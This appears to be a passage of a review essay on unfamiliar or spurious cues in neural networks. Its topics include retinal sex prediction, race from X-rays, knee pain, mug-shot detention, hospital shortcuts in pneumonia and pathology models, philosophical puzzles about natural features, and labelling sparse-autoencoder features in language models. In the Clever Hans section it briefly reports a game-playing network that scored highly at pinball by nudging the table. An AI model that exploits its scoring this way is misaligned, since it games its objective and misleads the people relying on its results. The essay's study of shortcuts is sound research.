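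Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result for sex. Other networks have since predicted sex from fundus photographs, though less accurately. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes two of them. Korot and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.93 with 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. Munk and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.80.

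These two teams also disagreed about where the cue is. Munk and colleagues pointed to the optic disc, as Poplin and colleagues had, while Korot and colleagues pointed to the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. On photographs from the other source, Korot's network was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea. There may well be several cues, with different networks using different ones.

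In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to turn the network's unknown cues into hypotheses that a person could check. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, 2023), an early version of the work, describes adapting an existing image network to predict sex from 4,746 photographs and then applying tools that explain a network's predictions. The team used what they learned to propose nine measurable differences between male and female eyes, and confirmed five on new data. According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference summary of the research, the blood vessels in male eyes are longer in total, have more nodes and branches, and cover a larger area in the upper quadrant nearest the temple. The region around the optic disc is also darker in men.

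The team then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists could tell men's eyes from women's no better than chance, and no better than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations better. That gain is large and consistent, but it doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, an average rise from 50% to 60% would be a gain of that size.

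So specialists had overlooked at least some of the features that distinguish male from female retinas, and they could learn to see them. But four of the five describe men's eyes as having more blood vessels, so they are unlikely to be independent. A feature can also differ between the sexes without the network relying on it. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study of residents of Kumejima in Japan, still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive, even after attempts to find them with heat maps and measurements. Some people may also have been able to tell sex from retinas before Delavari's work. The letter by Dieck and colleagues responded to a paper in which Yamashita and colleagues had described features that people can use to tell the sexes apart.

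The same group has since used this approach to study how a disease appears differently in men and women. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks could also predict sex from the eyes of people with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. If the men in such a data set were older or sicker than the women, a network could do well by recognising age or severe disease. The researchers therefore matched the two groups on age, ethnicity, severity of the disease and long-term blood sugar, according to VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* (2026). Their network did at least as well as earlier ones trained on small data sets, although it had fewer examples. They suggest that diseased eyes may have extra differences between the sexes, but comparing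 accuracies across different collections of photographs is only weak evidence for this.

### Race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that they do no better than chance when they try. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify it. They treated race as a social category and used patients' own descriptions of themselves as Asian, Black or White. Their three main collections contained chest X-rays of more than 200,000 patients. Networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and did nearly as well on a different collection. Networks also predicted race from X-rays of the hand and neck, chest CT scans, and mammograms,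 with AUCs mostly between 0.8 and 0.96.

The researchers first checked whether the networks were recognising a familiar average difference between the groups, such as body build or disease. They gave simple statistical models only these factors, and also altered the images in various ways.

| What the classifier received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
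| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |

Known factors therefore predict much less accurately than the networks do. Disease seems a poor explanation, because the networks did about as well on X-rays with no abnormal findings. However, a network trained on a data set in which the groups had equal rates of disease reached only 0.75. That network may have had less to learn from, since balancing a data set usually means discarding pictures, but the drop is large enough that disease may still play some part.

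Next, Gichoya and colleagues tried to find the cue by removing parts of the image. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail. Networks could still recognise race from filtered images that looked badly degraded to people. A high-pass filter keeps only edges and fine texture. Networks trained on these images stayed accurate even after the filter had removed every recognisable structure and the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. The AUC was above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels.

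The signal also has no clear location. Networks could usually predict race from one ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. They could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

The way hospitals take and process X-rays could explain a signal that is present everywhere in the image. Most simply, patients of different races may go to different hospitals with different machines. Gichoya and colleagues give good evidence against this explanation, since their networks also worked when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. But operators position each patient separately, and exposure and contrast can differ between patients on the same machine. If such settings differ by race in similar ways at many hospitals, a network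 that relies on them would also work on another hospital's images. A network that relies on anatomy would too, so testing on those images cannot distinguish the two explanations. Networks also did worse on photographs of X-rays than on the original digital files, so the signal depends at least partly on how the image was captured.

The accuracy may also come from many cues rather than one. Gichoya and colleagues concede that a combination of factors could account for some of it. Many small differences in build, bone, health and image processing could add up to a reliable prediction, just as 900 faint cues did in the artificial task. Their model of the combined known factors scored low, but it used only a few coarse measurements, so its score does not rule this out. In that case, networks would be using features that radiologists do not use, but the features would have little in common, and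 calling the combination a concept would be a stretch.

### Knee pain that the usual grade misses

Networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which shows that the image contains information radiologists do not read. It does not show how much of a network's prediction goes beyond what radiologists know, which is easier to estimate for knee pain. Doctors grade the severity of osteoarthritis on an X-ray from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. The grade is a poor guide to pain, since many people with a low grade have severe pain and some with visible damage have little.

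To find out whether X-rays contain more information about pain than the grade does, researchers trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used 25,049 observations of knees from 2,877 American patients, and tested the network on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10% for the grade. So the network picked up information about pain that the grade leaves out, although neither the network nor the grade predicts pain well.

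Radiologists had also scored the knees on 18 features besides the grade, such as bony spurs and narrowing of the joint. Together with the grade, these explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. A further check suggests that the remaining 27% was not mostly noise. A one-point difference in predicted pain went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain, and with a 0.95-point difference among knees with the same recorded features. If the unexplained part of the prediction were mostly noise, the second figure should have been much lower.

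Two details of the method make the 73% hard to interpret. The researchers trained the network to predict the radiologists' features as well as pain, which probably made it rely more on familiar cues than a network trained on pain alone might have. But radiologists had scored the 18 features only for patients who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers set the scores to zero for everyone else. Some of the unexplained 27% could therefore come from familiar features that nobody had recorded.

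Black patients reported pain that was, on average, 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43% of this gap, compared with 9% for differences in the grade. The predictions stayed nearly as informative when the researchers compared patients of the same race, income and education, which suggests that the network was not just recognising race, as networks can do from X-rays. Networks trained without any Black patients explained less of the gap than networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets.

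An equipment quirk probably doesn't explain most of this. When the researchers trained the network on data from four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, its predictions explained 13% of the variation in pain on average, compared with 14% for the original network and 10% for the grade. Heat maps highlighted the joint and its surroundings, where a doctor would look, but the researchers could not say which features of the knee the network was using.

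### Naming the cues in a mug shot

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, went further and developed a way for people to name a network's cues. They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk the defendant poses. The researchers trained one model on each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and a neural network on nothing but the pixels of the mug shot. The two models together had an AUC of 0.780 for predicting judges' decisions, and the mug shot alone had an AUC of 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the predictable signal that the face can supply is

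$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5}\approx 45\%.$$

By another measure, the share of variation explained, the figure is 27%. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall, and the rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest-scoring faces than for the quarter with the lowest. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that the network predicts judges' decisions, not defendants' behavior.

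They then measured how much of the network's prediction came from factors that researchers or the public already knew about. Volunteers rated the mug shots for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to people's reactions to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. To capture anything people could sense but not put into words, other volunteers looked at pairs of defendants and guessed which one the judge had jailed. These volunteers were right only 51.4% of the time. The ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

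To identify the rest, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed people pairs of faces that differed as little as possible except in the network's prediction. A heat map would not have helped. When they made one for a network that predicts age, it highlighted nearly the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age. A heat map also can't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction.

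Changing the pixels directly, as an attacker does to make an adversarial example, alters the predicted chance of jail but produces a picture that no longer looks like a real face. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a second system, a generative adversarial network, to produce realistic mug shots. One part generates faces, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The generator makes each face from a list of numbers, and similar lists give similar faces. The researchers picked a list at random and changed it in small steps, each in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. In one example, the predicted chance rose from 13% to 41% while the face remained realistic.

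They first tested this "morphing" on age, where they already knew the answer. Volunteers learned to pick the older face 97.8% of the time without being told what the difference was, and 81.5% of their descriptions of it mentioned age or hair colour.

Next, 54 volunteers each saw 50 pairs of faces that differed in the predicted likelihood of jail. They guessed which face in each pair had the higher likelihood and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy rose from close to chance to 67% after 30 pairs. When the researchers asked them to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the person looked. To test whether grooming was related to the network's predictions, the researchers had 343 other people rate it in 32,881 real mug shots. The network predicted a lower likelihood of jail for the better-groomed defendants.

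To find another feature, the researchers retrained the network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well groomed and had similar skin tones, so that it could not rely on either feature, and made new morphs. This time, about 22% of the comments described one of the faces as wider, rounder or heavier. Among real mug shots, faces rated as heavier had a lower predicted chance of jail. Judges were also less likely to jail defendants who were well groomed or had heavier faces.

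| Factors | Share of the variation in the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Sex only | 19.5% |
| All previously known factors, including sex | 22.3% |
| Grooming and heavy face only | 6.0% |
| All known factors, grooming and heavy face | 27.3% |

The two new features explain more of the variation in the network's predictions than any known factor except sex, but nearly three quarters of it remains unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, but not all. A difference of one percentage point in the network's prediction went with a difference of 0.70 points in the actual rate of detention, and this fell only to 0.58 after the researchers controlled for all the named factors, including the two new ones. They say that others could repeat the procedure to look for more features, though they don't know how many rounds would work.

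Grooming and a heavy face were apparently new to specialists too. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 people from a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on. Apart from race, none of them mentioned the defendant's appearance. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. But when they guessed which defendants judges had jailed, their guesses and the network's predictions each explained about 1.7% of the variation in judges' decisions in this small sample. Together they explained 3.4%, almost exactly the sum, which means that the specialists and the network were using largely different information. The specialists evidently responded to cues in faces that the network had missed, even though they could not fully describe them.

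These features are also an odd example of cues that people do not use, because the network learned them by predicting what human judges would do. If grooming influences judges, then they use it, whether or not they know it. In an experiment that varied the features at random, volunteers playing the judge were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. This suggests that the features have a direct effect, although real judges may behave differently from volunteers. The network probably found a cue that people use without realising it, unlike a pattern in the retina that no doctor had ever acted on.

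### How much is known about each cue

Researchers have not fully identified the cues in any of these cases. There are signs that equipment and sampling both contribute to the predictions, but researchers have not traced any of the predictions mainly to either.

| Prediction | Cues with a name | Signs of dependence on equipment or sample | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from retinas | Five differences in vessels and shading | Korot's network was less accurate on photographs from another source | How much of the accuracy the five explain |
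| Race from X-rays | None | Lower accuracy on photographs of X-rays | Nearly everything |
| Pain from knee X-rays | Radiologists' features, 73% of the prediction | Slightly weaker at new sites | What makes up the other 27% |
| Detention from mug shots | Known factors and two new ones, 27% of the prediction | Not tested outside one county | What makes up the other 73% |

All of the newly identified cues are easy to describe. Doctors already had the concept of a branching blood vessel, and everyone knows what a well-groomed person looks like. But the methods could hardly have found any other kind of cue, so these examples are only weak evidence that most unfamiliar cues are simple once someone points them out. Delavari and colleagues needed differences that a person could propose and measure. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed features that their generator could draw and that many volunteers would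 describe in similar words. A faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels would meet neither requirement, so it would remain unexplained.

The size of the unexplained part does not show how many unfamiliar cues there are. The unexplained 73% for mug shots and 27% for knees could each come from one strong feature that nobody has named or from thousands of weak ones. Some of these features might also be too narrow to count as concepts, if they only help predict the decisions of one county's judges.

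## How can a real but unfamiliar feature be told from a spurious one?

Networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray, but nobody has identified the cue they use, so it is not known how much of it comes from the body and how much from the way hospitals take the picture. This difference matters in a network that diagnoses disease, because an unfamiliar sign of disease could help patients anywhere, while a cue specific to one hospital will mislead doctors when another hospital adopts the network.

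### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented such a failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

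The higher figure was due in large part to a difference in how common pneumonia was at the two hospitals. It appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai one above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

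Networks can easily learn to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Another network that Zech and colleagues trained did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of a typical NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

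| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect from a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

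### Shortcuts in models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has measured how common shortcuts are across all current models, but researchers keep finding them where they look. The most systematic evidence comes from pathology, where hospitals stain and scan thin slices of tissue. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 large networks that can be adapted to many tasks. Using each network's activations, a simple classifier could tell tumour from normal tissue with 93–99% accuracy and identify which medical centre the tissue came from with 91–100% accuracy.

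They then compared the strength of the two signals by measuring whether each network placed an image closer to images of the same kind of tissue from other centres or to images of the other kind of tissue from the same centre. For seven of the 20 networks, the centre mattered more for the typical image. The share of images for which the centre mattered more ranged from 9% to 99% across the networks.

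A network can encode which medical centre an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. However, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced mistakes in classifying cancers to images of other cancers from the same centre, so at least some of this information affects predictions.

Models that combine pictures with text also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests them on 124 spurious correlations drawn from real data sets. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models could often answer questions about pictures they had never received. For every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without the pictures was larger than the gain from adding them.

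How heavily a model relies on a particular shortcut is harder to establish. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays and can serve as a shortcut. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 for collapsed lungs on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap for a classifier built on a newer medical model, with 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without. But another network had labeled which healthy patients had drains, and its labels were wrong for three of the five images the researchers inspected.

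### Patterns that the instrument helps to make

A cue that a network uses but people cannot see could be a real pattern in the world or noise that the network has memorised. Buckner argues that it could also be an artifact, a systematic pattern that the instrument and the world produce together. Lens flare is an example. The bright discs in a photograph taken towards the sun are not in the scene, but their position helps to show where the sun is.

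Buckner's other example, the Gibbs phenomenon, comes from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, the sum of the first n waves is

$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

Just after the jump, this sum overshoots the true value of 1. It peaks at about 1.18 with either five waves or 125, but with 125 the peak is 25 times closer to the jump. The overshoot is a very good guide to where the jump is, but anyone who took it for part of the signal would get the height wrong.

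Other cues that people cannot see are properties of the object itself. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, whereas most people have three, so two patches of plumage that reflect light differently can look alike to us but very different to a bird.

Artifacts complicate Freiesleben's division of features into four kinds. An artifact can be predictive in every data set made with the same type of instrument, so it would look like a reliable cue that people do not use.

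### Why trust "green" more than "grue"?

Perhaps features that people find natural deserve more trust than the strange ones networks find. Buckner connects this idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, and since t has not arrived, every one is also grue. The same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors after t.

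Whether the definition of a color word mentions a time depends on which words a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" (green before time t, blue after it) and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green after it) would define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. The mention of a time therefore does not show that "grue" is artificial. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because we have long used it to classify things and make predictions.

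The philosopher W. V. Quine thought evolution could justify the preference for features that strike us as natural. Our ancestors survived partly by noticing similarities that remained useful, so these features are probably a decent guide to the future.

This gives people a reason to trust familiar features, but no comparable reason to distrust unfamiliar ones. Our ancestors had no use for the fine texture of an X-ray, so evolution would not have made it stand out to us even if it were an excellent sign of disease. Buckner adds that Quine expected mature sciences to replace our intuitive sense of similarity with the features that work best in successful theories. If networks find features that seem unnatural but predict well on new data, then by Quine's standard scientists may have reason to use them.

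The shop's catalogue from earlier has a similar problem to the emeralds. Within one catalogue, "has grey paper behind it" can predict the label as well as "isn't knitted" does, and the two rules give different answers only in other shops. Researchers can visit another shop today, whereas nobody can examine an emerald after t until t arrives. No finite number of visits would rule out every grue-like rule, but visits can rule out the rivals that researchers have reason to worry about, such as rules that rely on the paper or the hospital.

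### Clever Hans and his smarter relative

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks whose success depends on cues that fail elsewhere. One such network scored very well at a pinball video game by nudging the table instead of using the flippers, but a real pinball machine would have shut down after a few nudges.

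In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), the philosopher Florian Boge worries that a network could succeed by tracking a feature that holds up widely but that people cannot recognise and have no concept for. Scientists would then have accurate predictions without understanding why they were accurate.

Boge doubts that such a network would have a concept of the feature. People can connect a concept to other concepts, revise it, and use it for new purposes, but networks often fail when their task changes slightly. Boge therefore uses the term "functional concept proxy" for something inside a network that has the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others.

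For example, SciNet, a network for analysing physics experiments, learned to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. It had to compress the information about the pendulum into three numbers. One came to track how strongly the motion was damped, another tracked the strength of the restoring force, and the third hardly varied. For this task, the first two numbers served the same purpose as a physicist's concepts. But Boge points out that the researchers could identify them easily only because they already knew which quantities to compare them with. If the network had been trained on a system that nobody understood, the numbers might have been just as useful but impossible to name.

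Boge considers a case like this likely but does not claim to have found one. Whether such a case would support Freiesleben's speculation about numbers depends partly on how "concept" is defined. A functional concept proxy sorts inputs and is useful in a task, so Freiesleben would count it as a concept but Boge would not.

### What happens at another hospital?

A network that relies on a spurious feature and one that relies on a real feature can perform equally well on the data they learned from. The obvious way to tell them apart is to test them on new people and new equipment, as Zech and colleagues did in Indiana. Hospitals that buy a prediction system have good reason to run the same kind of test. The developer of an early system for predicting sepsis reported AUCs of 0.76–0.83, but according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), researchers who tested it on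 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63.

A drop like this does not show that the cue was spurious, because the patients, the machines and the labelling standards all change together when a network moves to another hospital. For example, many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave their wards, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A real sign of disease could become harder to detect because the new patients have milder cases or the new scanner is less sharp. It helps to change one thing at a time, for instance by scanning the same tissue on two machines.

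Good results at a new hospital are not conclusive either, as the example of race in X-rays showed. Equipment can also differ within one hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error. They later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

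### Do other networks find the same cue?

If networks with different designs and training methods all pick up a cue, it is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. This test can expose the malfunctions that Nakkiran produced, which affected a single network, but it cannot show that the cue belongs to the thing in the picture. All 20 of the pathology networks that Grisi and colleagues tested had picked up which medical centre an image came from. So had a network trained on natural images, from which a classifier could identify the centre with 91% accuracy. The networks agree because staining and scanning leave traces in the images.

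Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a cue can be a property of the objects and still help little in some kinds of training. This problem affects Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods.

### Changing the cue on purpose

Researchers can learn more by changing only the suspected cue. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invisible Shortcuts* with the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in photographs. They randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. Then they recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise.

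As p rose, the networks became better at recognising the compression setting. With strong correlations, they also became worse at classifying the original photographs, but better at classifying test pictures recompressed in the same way as the training set. When p was zero, the networks could hardly recognise the setting. A network trained on the original ImageNet recognised it better, which suggests that ordinary photographs already contain a weaker version of this shortcut.

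Since the researchers created the correlation themselves, the experiment is strong evidence that such correlations cause networks to use compression traces. But they already knew which cue to change, and according to *SPELUNKA* (2026), finding spurious correlations that nobody has anticipated is still a challenge. Covering parts of an image can narrow the search, but *Mask of Truth* warns that a network may look at the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there. *RoentMod* (2025) instead edits X-rays with an image generator, though a generator may leave traces of its own.

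To find out where a cue comes from, researchers have to change how the picture is made, for example by using a different scanner or staining method, because editing a finished picture does not show the cue's source.

### Asking people which features belong

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to sort the five most important features that one network used for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each feature, five online workers saw the pictures that activated it most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and decided whether it was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called a feature "core" if most workers chose the main object, and "spurious" otherwise. Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, including fingers for "band aid" and food for "plate".

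They then added a little noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much accuracy a standard ResNet50 lost. The model normally recognised drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise on a core region such as the bird's head lowered that by at most 4.6 percentage points, while noise on a spurious region such as the water lowered it by at least 41.5.

Human labels work well for cues like these but poorly for unfamiliar ones. The workers judged whether a feature was part of the object, not whether it predicted reliably. A scanner trace that happened to lie on the duck could therefore be labeled core, while a habitat that predicted ducks everywhere would be labeled spurious. Singla and Feizi also took their features from an adversarially trained network. Such features are easier for people to interpret, but they include few of the fragile ones that people are most likely to miss. Singla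 and Feizi acknowledge that the method may not work for cues that no highlighted region can show.

### Following one cue through the tests

A hypothetical example shows how the tests can be used together. Suppose a network predicts from tumour slides whether the cancer will return, with an AUC of 0.80. Researchers trace part of its performance to faint, wide bands across the slides that no pathologist has noticed. The bands alone give an AUC of 0.70.

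Filtering out the bands lowers the network's AUC to 0.74. Adding bands to other slides raises the predicted risk, while adding equally strong random patterns does not, so the network uses the bands. Networks of three other designs also detect them, and in four other hospitals the bands still give an AUC of 0.69. These results alone do not establish that the bands are a new sign of dangerous tumours.

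However, all five hospitals use the same model of scanner. When the researchers rescan the original slides at a finer resolution, the bands disappear, and the AUC of the measure that detected them falls to 0.51. The bands are an artifact, like the shimmering stripes that appear when a television camera's pixel grid overlaps with the regular pattern of a finely striped shirt.

That comparison suggests that something in the tissue is evenly spaced. The researchers use a microscope to measure the gaps between the fibres around the tumour cells. More even gaps are associated with a higher risk of the cancer returning, with an AUC of 0.72, and the association also holds on slides from the other hospitals. Pathologists can see the fibres but have never used their spacing to judge risk.

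| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or add the bands | Predictions change | That the network ignores them |
| Train other networks | They use the bands too | A quirk of one network |
| Visit four other hospitals | AUC of 0.69 | A quirk of one hospital |
| Rescan the same slides | AUC of 0.51 | That the bands are in the tissue |
| Measure the fibres directly | AUC of 0.72 | That only the scanner is involved |

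The researchers would have mistaken an artifact for a property of tumours if they had stopped after visiting the hospitals, and thrown away a useful clue if they had stopped after the rescan. The even spacing of the fibres is an unfamiliar cue because pathologists do not yet use it. It might still only reflect something familiar, such as the patient's age, so the researchers would next compare patients of the same age who had the same treatment.

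### Useful for what?

A sceptic could object that labels like "artifact" and "spurious" depend on what a feature is used for. A doctor could use the Gibbs overshoot to time a patient's heartbeats, because it marks sudden changes in the signal, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous. Camera and compression traces are a nuisance when a network has to recognise ducks, but Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to them partly explains why some networks are good at detecting AI-generated pictures.

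The chest drain is a harder case, because testing at more hospitals may never expose it. Doctors everywhere insert drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the cue could predict well at every hospital. A hospital could use the cue to count the collapsed lungs it treated last year. But in an emergency department, the patients who most need a diagnosis do not have a drain yet, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network that relied on drains could miss them. A sepsis model has the same problem if it relies on records of what doctors did once they suspected sepsis.

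The sceptic is right that no test can show that a cue is suitable for every use. But once someone has specified the inputs, including when the prediction has to be made, whether a cue predicts well is a matter of fact, as with the knit of a sweater. Where the cue comes from does not depend on anyone's purpose. The bands on the slides come partly from the scanner's grid whether or not a hospital finds them useful. Purposes do affect how many features are useful, since the chest drain would be useful for the hospital's records but not for its emergency department.

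## Do language models have concepts without human names?

Tumour tissue can easily contain patterns that people have not noticed, because nobody designed it. But language models learn mainly from text, which people wrote using concepts they already had, so one would expect most of a language model's concepts to have human names.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers the strong claim that anything that learns a human language also learns the categories built into it. The essay accepts this in part, but predicts that advanced systems will develop unfamiliar concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own. Everyday concepts such as "dog" have changed much less.

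Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that current models form concepts, but that these are "inherited from the training distribution." They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics, and doubt that any current system would come up with the concept "number" and keep it for later use. In their view, a new concept is worth keeping if it shortens the solutions to a family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its definition. For example, a concept that takes 50 bits to define and saves 5 bits per problem is worth keeping if it applies to more than ten problems.

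A concept could meet that standard without having a human name, and a model could learn it from human text even if none of the writers had the concept. In the 1960s, statisticians worked out who had written the disputed essays in the Federalist Papers partly from how often each candidate used words like "upon". The candidates probably didn't know their writing had this pattern. Learning many such patterns would help a model predict text.

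In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the opposite premise, that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. They expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on closer inspection, and they think the gap will widen as machines surpass people. But they assume this difference instead of demonstrating it, and one of their main examples is a surprising move by a Go program, which is weak evidence about models trained on text. They also concede that people could perhaps describe any machine concept in existing words, if at great length. If so, people could communicate even about concepts that have no name.

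### Splitting a layer's activity into features

To find out which concepts a model has, researchers need to look inside it. Individual units are a poor guide, because many respond to several unrelated things, possibly as a result of superposition. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these things by rebuilding a layer's activations h from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Their training minimises

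$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|,\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i .$$

Here d_i is the direction that represents feature i, z_i is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Newer versions limit the number of active features in other ways.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies a sparse autoencoder for a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) with fewer than 5,000 numbers. The autoencoder describes those numbers with about 16,000 features, about 60 of which are active at a time.

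Unlike concept activation vectors, sparse autoencoders do not require people to supply examples of a concept in advance, so they could find concepts that people lack. But a sparse autoencoder produces only a numbered list of directions, one for each feature. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and prompt a language model to describe what they have in common. They then test the description by having a language model use it to predict which other passages will activate the feature. Engels and colleagues tested 1,000 features at a time this way, using 70 passages that activated each feature to varying degrees and 50 that did not.

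### Why labels favour familiar concepts

This procedure can confirm a concept only if someone can put it into words. If a feature tracks something real that can't be described briefly, any short description of it will predict badly and the feature will get a low score. Researchers generally treat low scores as a fault in the autoencoder, so they have an incentive to develop methods that produce more features with names.

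A high score can also mislead. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a unit in an earlier language model that became known as the "sentiment neuron" because its activity matched the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. That label makes it easy to overlook cases where the unit's activity and human judgements differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which builds a library of more than 33,000 concepts, warns that a language model can give a fluent, plausible name to a statistical pattern that nobody would recognise as a concept. People also impose categories when they interpret groups of features. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) notes that researchers sort related features into "supernodes" by hand.

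The share of features that resist description is hard to determine. The labelling model writes a description for every feature, so the share depends on how poorly a description must predict the feature's activations before researchers count it as a failure. Even if researchers agreed on the share, we could not use it to count the concepts that lack names, because the autoencoder itself can create strange features.

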